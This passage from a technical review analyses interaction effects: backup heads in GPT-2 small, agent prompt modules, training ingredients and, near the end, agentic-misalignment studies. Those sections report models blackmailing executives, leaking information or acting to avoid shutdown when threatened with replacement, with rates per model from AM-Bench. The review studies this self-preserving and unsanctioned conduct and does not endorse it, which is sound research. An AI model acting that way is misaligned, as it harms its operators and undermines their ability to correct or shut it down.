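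Compiled programs also show how the choice of components affects an interaction. *Mechanistic Tomography* presents tests on two programs that detect an A followed by a B. An additive model predicted the output perfectly when the components included the finished detector. For the same computation, when the components included only the detector's inputs, an additive model explained about half the variance, and adding the product of the two inputs explained the rest.

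### Finding backups by conditional removal

Gong and colleagues designed a search for heads that become important after others fail. Their method, conditional co-ablation, works in three steps:

1. Remove each candidate head from the full model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the three name movers, then remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much the second change exceeds the first.

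The method measures the size of a change as a squared distance between outputs over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's normal probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a head has no effect in the full model, its score is the size of its combined interactions with the name movers.

The ranking's score is the probability that it places a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. Ranking heads by single removals from the full model scored 0.603, ranking them by single removals after the name movers were gone scored 0.758, and ranking them by the difference between the two states scored 0.941. A version that used only the candidate's pair terms with each name mover still scored 0.927, so higher-order terms added little to the ranking. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage, change in output and depth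 in the model, gave an average score of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

The group losses given earlier also suggest compensation. The loss is 0.28 when the name movers are removed and 1.30 when the backups are also removed. The larger loss is 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, which makes the sum about 0.7. If the separate effects are those of the two groups, their contrast is about −0.6.

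The backups' effect on the margin grew with the number of name movers removed. It was 0.046 with none removed, 0.059 with one, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with three. Random heads showed no such growth. In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the full model, so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

These results do not show that the backups do all the repair. Gong and colleagues also measured direct contributions, meaning how far each head's output pushes the final logits towards one name or the other. Their totals for each group were:

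| Heads | Full model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The other heads changed slightly more than the documented backups. The negative name movers probably explain much of this, since they have less to suppress when the name movers stop writing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers changes the effect of L10H7 alone from −1.25 to +0.27. Removing the name movers therefore seems to do little damage both because some heads write more in favour of the right name, which is backup in the ordinary sense, and because others stop writing against it, which is not.

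### Why the studies differ about individual backups

Gong and colleagues treat all eight heads as backups that compensate for the name movers, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no response in three of them. Both groups used the same three name movers and the same eight backups, so the choice of heads cannot explain the disagreement.

They did use different replacements. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero by default, which removes everything a head writes. Output from an altered prompt still carries information about the sentence template, and a name mover may then write one of the new names. However, when Gong and colleagues repeated their search with mean, resample and random Gaussian replacements, the score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. This makes the replacement a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out an effect of the altered names, because their resampling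 used normal prompts.

The choice of outcome matters more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured changes in the name margin, whereas Gong and colleagues measured changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect Gong and colleagues measured lay in the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore rank highly in their search because its effect on other words has grown.

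A head's direct contribution in favour of the right name may also grow without its removal hurting performance more, because later heads can offset the change. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by growth in direct contribution, they identified the eight documented backups even more accurately, with a score of 0.971. This ranking resembles the method Wang and colleagues used to find the backups, and it leaves out how later layers react.

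The two studies are compatible at the group level. The average effect of a backup in the full model was 0.056 in one and 0.046 in the other, and both found that this effect grew after the name movers were removed. The group result cannot show that every backup contributes. Even in the search by Gong and colleagues, only four of the top eight candidates were documented backups.

Evidence from other models is more limited. Gong and colleagues applied the method to induction heads in eight other models, where the heads it selected completed a partial circuit better than random heads did, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small with different sets of removed heads, the rank correlation between the score and a separate measure of repair averaged only 0.12.

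### What survives a change of removal method

*Mechanistic Tomography* reports contrasts between whole groups under two removal methods. The experiment used 128 pairs of names in eight prompt conditions, made from four sentence frames with the names in either order. Mean ablation used each head's average output on the same template. The results, averaged over the eight conditions, were:

| Groups | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
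|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | −1.08 | −1.27 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | −1.83 | −1.68 |
| Backups and negative name movers | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| Three-way remainder | +0.32 | +0.60 |

The pair contrasts have the same signs and the same order of size under both methods, and the order was the same in every prompt condition. The largest interaction does not involve the backups. Under mean ablation, removing the negative name movers still raises the margin by 0.44 when the name movers are absent. The earlier estimate of −2.27 for this contrast was calculated as if this effect were zero.

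The single effects are less stable. Removing the name movers costs 0.304 under mean ablation. For zero ablation, the effect follows from the other published values. Removing the negative name movers has an effect of −2.335, removing both groups has an effect of −0.769, and the contrast is −1.681:

D(name movers) = −1.681 + 2.335 − 0.769 = −0.115

Removing the name movers slightly improves the average margin under zero ablation. Judged by single removals, these heads would therefore seem to help or hurt depending on the ablation method, although their contrast with the negative name movers changes by less than a tenth.

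The three-way remainder, the part of the loss from removing all three groups that the single effects and pair terms leave unexplained, is nearly twice as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation. It also equals the change in a pair's contrast when the third group is removed. Removing the negative name movers changes the contrast between name movers and backups from −1.08 to −1.40 under mean ablation and from −1.27 to −1.87 under zero ablation. The compensation is therefore stronger without the negative heads, but the size of the increase depends on the ablation method.

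The contrasts for the early MLP layers in the Greater-Than task also had the same signs under mean and zero ablation. But both methods are drastic interventions, so this agreement does not show that the same interactions would appear under a mild one.

### Predicting removals that nobody has measured

If interactions matter, including them should improve predictions for new combinations of removed heads. The experiment in *Mechanistic Tomography* used 240 removal patterns on one prompt template, with mean ablation. The baseline model was additive across groups, but it allowed the effect of each group to depend in any way on how many of its heads were missing. Interaction terms multiplied the share of heads missing from one group by the share missing from another. The results on patterns held back from the fitting were:

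| Model | Mean absolute error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 75.2% |
| With name movers × backups | 0.377 | 77.4% |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 88.7% |
| With backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 75.4% |
| With all three terms | 0.236 | 90.7% |

The interaction term for name movers and negative name movers cut the error by a third. The term for name movers and backups, the interaction this circuit is best known for, cut it by only about 2%. The contrast for that pair is large when both whole groups are missing, but most removal patterns leave some heads of each group in place. The experiment also included extra patterns with at least two name movers missing, which should have favoured the term for name movers and backups.

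Elsewhere, additive models do well without interaction terms. One test changed Qwen-2.5-7B's activations in eight layers at once, along directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, and measured the model's tendency to refuse. An additive model explained 98.29% of the variance on new combinations of changes, and adding all 28 pair terms raised this to 98.35%. The change in mean error was indistinguishable from zero, although an improvement of up to 5.65% was also consistent with the data. In the sparse-autoencoder study by Ma, Mei and Sala, interactions likewise accounted for a median of about 2% of the variance on subject–verb agreement.

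The Qwen experiment added directions to the activations, and the sparse-autoencoder experiment removed random halves of a set of features, so neither result is directly comparable with removing whole heads. Both results still suggest that the indirect-object circuit is a poor guide to the usual size of interactions. Researchers keep studying this circuit because it contains backup and suppression, so it is likely to show stronger interactions than a typical set of components.

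### The backups and the purity criterion

None of these studies set in advance a margin m for purity on removal, but their values show at which margins a pair could pass. Ignoring signs, m must be at least the larger single effect and less than the contrast. Under the stricter condition, the contrast must also exceed 3m.

For the individual heads measured by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, five of the eight fail at every margin. L10H6, L9H7, L10H1, L9H0 and L10H10 all have single effects larger than their contrasts with the name movers. The remaining three also depend on what removing the name movers costs under the same method:

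- **L10H2** has a single effect of 0.05 and a contrast of −0.26, so it can pass only if removing the name movers changes the margin by less than 0.26. The loss of 0.28 that Gong and colleagues measured with zero ablation would be slightly too large.
- **L11H9** has a contrast of only −0.07, so the effect of removing the name movers would have to be smaller still.
- **L11H2** could pass with a margin between 0.36 and 0.60, but this would mean ignoring the substantial harm it does in the full model. It fails the stricter condition.

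Pairing L10H2 with the single name mover L9H9 does not help. Their contrast is −0.146, and removing L9H9 alone costs 0.294.

Taken as wholes, the two groups come closer to a pure interaction. On the original prompt template in *Mechanistic Tomography*, removing the name movers lowered the name margin by 0.463, removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, and removing both lowered it by 1.869. The contrast is −1.056, so the pair passes for negligibility margins between about 0.46 and 1.06. The values from Gong and colleagues imply a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, if the separate effects are again those of the two groups. Even at the lower end of that range, a loss of about 16% of the original name margin counts as negligible, and the pair doesn't meet the stricter condition in either set of results. The groups partly replace each other, but each also contributes while the other is working.

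Sign reversal, like purity, is a reason to trust an interaction. If removing one component reverses the sign of another's effect, no change of outcome scale can make the two effects additive. On the average margins, removing the name movers reverses the effects of two heads: L11H2, from −0.36 to +0.24, and L10H7, from −1.25 to +0.27. Neither head behaves like the spare copy that "backup" suggests. The effect of L10H2, the clearest backup, is positive in both conditions, so the evidence for its interaction depends more on logits being the right scale.

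## Interactions measured among prompt elements, agent modules and training choices

An agent or a training recipe usually has far fewer components than a model has attention heads, so an experimenter can sometimes run every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this for five modules of an agent, each of which adds a block of instructions to the prompt:

- **Planning** tells the model to divide the task into sub-goals.
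- **Tool use** describes the functions the model can call and how to submit an answer.
- **Memory** carries observations from one step to the next.
- **Reasoning** asks the model to set out its thinking step by step.
- **Reflection** asks the model to evaluate its own work after each step.

The main experiment tested all 32 subsets of the five modules with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The outcome is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

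Tool use alone scored highest, at 0.284, while all five modules together scored 0.210. The best of 32 results from a single run is likely to be partly luck, so Liu repeated 16 configurations with ten random seeds. The averages were 0.233 for tool use alone and 0.177 for the full set (p = 0.023, or 0.046 without the original seed). On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the best subset was tool use, reasoning and reflection, which reached 43% accuracy, against 24% for the full set. The gap was smaller in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, the best subset scored 0.441 and the full set 0.372, but the difference was not significant. In Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone and the full set scored almost the same, 0.396 and 0.398.

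### Are the agent modules additive?

Liu fitted an additive regression, with one term per module, to the 32 scores of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, one per configuration. Its R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.916, and adding ten pair terms raised it to 0.937. But when Liu predicted each configuration's score from the other 31, adding the pair terms lowered R² from 0.872 to 0.748. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive and that developers can assess each module independently.

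The high R² of the additive model comes mostly from tool use, which alone accounts for 86% of the variance in the published scores. Configurations average 0.204 with tool use and 0.043 without it. Liu acknowledges that part of this difference is an artefact, because agents without the tool module also lack the instructions for submitting an answer. Among the 16 configurations that include tool use, the additive effects of the other four modules explain only 37% of the variance.

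The fall in the cross-validated R² shows that the pair terms were estimated too poorly to improve prediction. With 16 parameters fitted to 32 scores, each pair's average contrast has a standard error of about 0.022 and a 95% interval of about ±0.046. The average effects of the four modules other than tool use lie between −0.033 and +0.012, so the regression could fail to detect an interaction larger than any of these effects.

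The regression doesn't provide good evidence for pairwise interactions either. The ten pair terms raised R² by 0.021, less than the 0.032 or so that ten columns of random numbers would have added on average. Liu also cites a difference of 25.3 in favour of the additive model on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The penalty for ten extra terms is 34.7, which accounts for the whole difference. The additive model is better for predicting scores from this dataset, but the data are too noisy to show that the modules don't interact.

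Liu's own examples of interaction are hard to reconcile with the advice to assess modules independently. Reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone, but raises it by 0.094 when added to planning, tool use and reflection. But both figures come from a single seed, and over ten seeds the loss of 0.068 shrinks to 0.018.

### Contrasts that disappear on repetition

The ten-seed averages that Liu published are enough to calculate five contrasts and compare them with the single-seed values:

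| Pair | Other modules present | One seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and reflection | Planning, tool use, reasoning | −0.107 | +0.007 |
| Memory and reflection | Tool use | +0.096 | +0.006 |
| Reasoning and reflection | Tool use | +0.126 | +0.045 |
| Planning and reflection | Tool use, reasoning | +0.053 | −0.016 |
| Planning and reasoning | Tool use | +0.010 | −0.023 |

The ten-seed contrasts have standard errors of 0.022 to 0.026 if the four cells are independent. The memory and reflection contrast of −0.107 is the largest full-system contrast in the single-seed data, but it disappears in the ten-seed averages. The same contrast in the 70B model is −0.111, also from one seed. Without the ten-seed averages, this would look like a successful replication in a larger model.

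Only the contrast between reasoning and reflection remains about two standard errors from zero. Liu reports a three-way effect of +0.175 for these two modules and tool use, and describes it as exploratory. This effect is the difference between the reasoning-reflection contrast when tool use is present (+0.126) and when it is absent (−0.048). Since the contrast with tool use present fell to +0.045 over ten seeds, the three-way effect is probably much smaller than reported.

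An ordinary ablation table from the single-seed data would have shown these losses:

| Module removed from the full set | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.183 |
| Reasoning | 0.068 |
| Reflection | 0.000 |
| Planning | −0.003 |
| Memory | −0.044 |

A developer reading this table would keep tool use and reasoning and drop the rest. That pair averaged 0.215 over ten seeds, which is not significantly below the 0.233 for tool use alone, so removing one module at a time would have worked quite well here. In results from one seed, planning and reflection also appear to be pure on removal. Removing either changes the score by at most 0.003, while removing both lowers it by 0.027, giving a contrast of −0.030. The standard deviation between seeds for a single configuration is about 0.04, so effects this small from one seed cannot establish purity, and no pair in the study meets the criterion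 reliably.

Adding modules one at a time also works better than Liu suggests. In the published GSM8K scores, adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result. This contradicts Liu's claim that a developer who starts from tool use would stop there because every single addition lowers accuracy.

Liu also tested whether prompt length explains the losses by comparing sets of two and four modules with meaningless text of equal length. The modules scored 0.198 and 0.177, and the padding scored 0.031 and 0.024. The padding scores are similar to those of agents without tool use, so the padding probably replaced the tool instructions too. If it did, the test does not rule out an effect of length. A better control would keep the tool instructions and replace only the other modules.

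### Five training ingredients

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied a factorial design to training. The baseline was a language model with 51 million parameters, and each run used about 300 million tokens of text. Five switches changed the recipe:

- **G** adds a gate to the output of each attention layer and makes the feed-forward layers narrower to compensate.
- **M** updates most of the weight matrices with Muon, a newer optimiser, instead of the standard AdamW.
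- **S** adds extra normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers.
- **E** replaces most feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts, many small networks of which each token uses only a few.
- **H** replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of the text.

Sengupta ran the 16 configurations in which an odd number of switches is on: five with one switch, ten with three and one with all five. Each was trained with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. The outcome is the loss on unseen text in nats per token, and lower is better. On average, E reduced the loss by 0.098, M by 0.051, H by 0.037 and S by 0.019. G increased it by 0.002, which is within the noise.

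Repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. After a correction for 15 comparisons, a reported contrast had to exceed 0.0043 to be distinguishable from noise, and six of the ten pairs did. The largest contrast was +0.0122, between Muon (M) and H. Sengupta uses the half-difference convention, so the raw contrast is about +0.024 nats. Because the outcome is a loss, the positive sign means that the two together reduce it by less than the sum of their separate reductions. H reduces the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by 0.024 with it.

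The conclusion depends on the choice of convention. Sengupta adds the noise margin to 0.0122 and gets about 0.017, which is below the study's practical bound of 0.02 nats. But in raw form, the contrasts for M and H, G and M, and S and E are all between 0.022 and 0.025 nats in size, so these interactions matter if 0.02 nats is the smallest difference that matters to a builder.

The second seed supports the results. Contrasts from the two seeds correlated at 0.94 across the ten pairs, and the three largest from the original seed kept their signs and again exceeded the single-seed margin of 0.0060. Repeating the runs also corrected the noise estimate. An initial method, which infers noise from the spread of the effects themselves, had put the variation between runs nearly six times too high and hidden the benefit of S.

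Aliasing remains a problem that more seeds cannot solve. Turning one switch on or off changes whether the number of active switches is odd or even, so this design never includes all four cells of a pair in the same context. The contrast for M and H is an average over contexts, and it is mixed with the three-way interaction of G, S and E. Sengupta interprets it as a pairwise effect only on the assumption that higher-order effects are negligible.

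Another result in the paper casts doubt on that assumption. Sengupta also trained the baseline with every switch off, and adding G to it reduced the loss by 0.019. The single and pair contrasts from the same seed predict an increase of 0.001. The gap of 0.020 is almost four times its standard error of about 0.005, although it depends on a single baseline run. Some interactions among three or more ingredients are therefore probably too large to ignore.

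Sengupta ran no configuration with four switches on, so the study has no results for removing a single ingredient from the complete recipe. It therefore cannot show whether any pair is pure on removal, and it has no ordinary ablation table to compare with the factorial results. Adding ingredients to the baseline one at a time would have made G look as useful as S does on average. In the factorial data, G reduces the loss by about 0.010 without Muon but increases it by 0.013 with Muon. This reversal would explain G's small average effect, if higher-order effects do not distort the two figures.

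### Goals, harms and manipulation in prompts

Prompt elements are easy to combine, but testing every combination does not show whether they interact if a paper reports only average effects. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses one factor in the system prompt with four manipulative styles in the user's message: directive control, personal derogation, conditional approval and denial of reality. The experiment tests all 32 combinations on the same questions, but its primary results are average marginal effects.

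*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested additivity directly. The prompts gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. The model answered with a single token, and the outcome was the logit of the harmful option minus the logit of refusal. In separate prompts, the model compared pairs of goals and pairs of harms, which gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score.

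An additive combination of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in held-out conflicts. If the effects are exactly additive, the contrast for any two goals and any two harms is zero in log odds. The published fit doesn't show how close the model comes to this, because the unexplained variation could come from interactions or from additive effects of particular goals and harms that the two scores miss. A regression with a separate term for every goal and every harm would distinguish these explanations. Purity on removal doesn't apply here, because the experiment replaces one goal or harm with another instead of removing it.

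### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic studied what they called agentic misalignment, in which a model takes a harmful action, such as blackmailing an executive, to avoid being replaced or to protect its goal. They varied whether the model's goal conflicted with its company's goals and whether the model itself faced a threat. Both factors increased harmful behaviour, but that is not enough to determine the interaction contrast between them.

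Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built on this work at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments, three of which they adapted from Anthropic's. They measured unsanctioned behaviour, such as leaking information or suppressing a message. They set 12 factors, including goal conflict and the threat of replacement, at random and independently of each other. In the environments that vary both of these, the 628,653 samples therefore cover every combination of the two.

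However, they fitted logistic regressions with no interaction terms and did not publish the rates for the four combinations, so the contrast cannot be calculated from the paper. They tested some other pairs, such as goal instructions and whether the action would work, and found no significant interactions. They give three reasons for not going further: interaction terms are less certain, many would average out across models and environments, and they are probably smaller than the main effects. If interactions average out across environments, that is a reason to analyse each environment separately. The claim that they are smaller than the main effects is a guess, which could be tested with the data they already have.

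One environment suggests why it would be worth testing. When a user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models almost never disobeyed unless there was a goal conflict. If the rate stays near zero without a conflict, whether or not the model is under threat, the threat has no effect there. The contrast then equals whatever the threat adds once a conflict is present. (Järviniemi and colleagues caution that many of these refusals were reasonable requests for clarification.)

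The team has released its transcripts, so others could calculate the missing contrast. For example, Claude Opus 4 has 2,050 samples in one of the environments adapted from Anthropic's, and it misbehaved in 71% of them. Given the sampling probabilities, about 128 of the 2,050 samples should have neither a conflict nor a threat, and the other three cells should be larger. The contrast would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large interaction in a single model.

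### Threat and opportunity in AM-Bench

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete 2×2 table, but for a different pair of factors. In each of its 35 scenarios, an agent doing routine work discovers a threat and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an office assistant learns that its operators will shut it down on 8 May and that an administrator could extend its operation. Some scenarios threaten the agent's existence and others threaten its goals, but none does both, so the benchmark gives no contrast between goal conflict and replacement. Zhang and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of threat to future work.

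They did remove the threat, the opportunity or both. These are the percentages of responses that a judge model classified as misaligned, with the contrast in percentage points:

| Model | Both | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 | −5.6 |
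| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 | −5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 0.7 | +6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 1.1 | +9.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 | −3.1 |

Zhang and colleagues collected 25 responses per condition. They report rates as low as 0.3%, which implies 25 responses per scenario, or about 875 in each cell. The standard errors of the contrasts are then at most 2.8 points for this set of scenarios, and four contrasts remain significant after a correction for ten tests: those of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. Two are positive and two negative, so the models do not share a single pattern.

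The paper emphasises that misalignment in both Gemini models rises substantially when threat and opportunity occur together, but the interaction contrast is positive for Gemini 3 Flash and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result also depends on the scale. In log odds, the contrast is negative for all seven models with a misalignment rate above 0.0% when neither factor is present. These include DeepSeek-R1, although its baseline depends on only about ten responses.

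In GPT-5.4 mini, the threat's effect on misalignment depends on whether an opportunity is present, so removing one factor at a time could mislead. When an opportunity is present, the threat appears to reduce misalignment, since removing it raises the rate from 14.3% to 18.1%. With no opportunity, adding the threat raises the rate from 0.5% to 2.3%.

GPT-5.5 comes closest to purity on removal. Removing the threat lowers its rate by 1.3 points, removing the opportunity lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 4.2. These estimates meet the basic criterion for margins between 1.3 and 2.5 points, but not the stricter one. The 95% interval for the contrast, about −4.6 to −0.4, is too wide to confirm even the basic criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to purity on addition, since either factor alone adds at most 1.9 points and the two together add 7.0.
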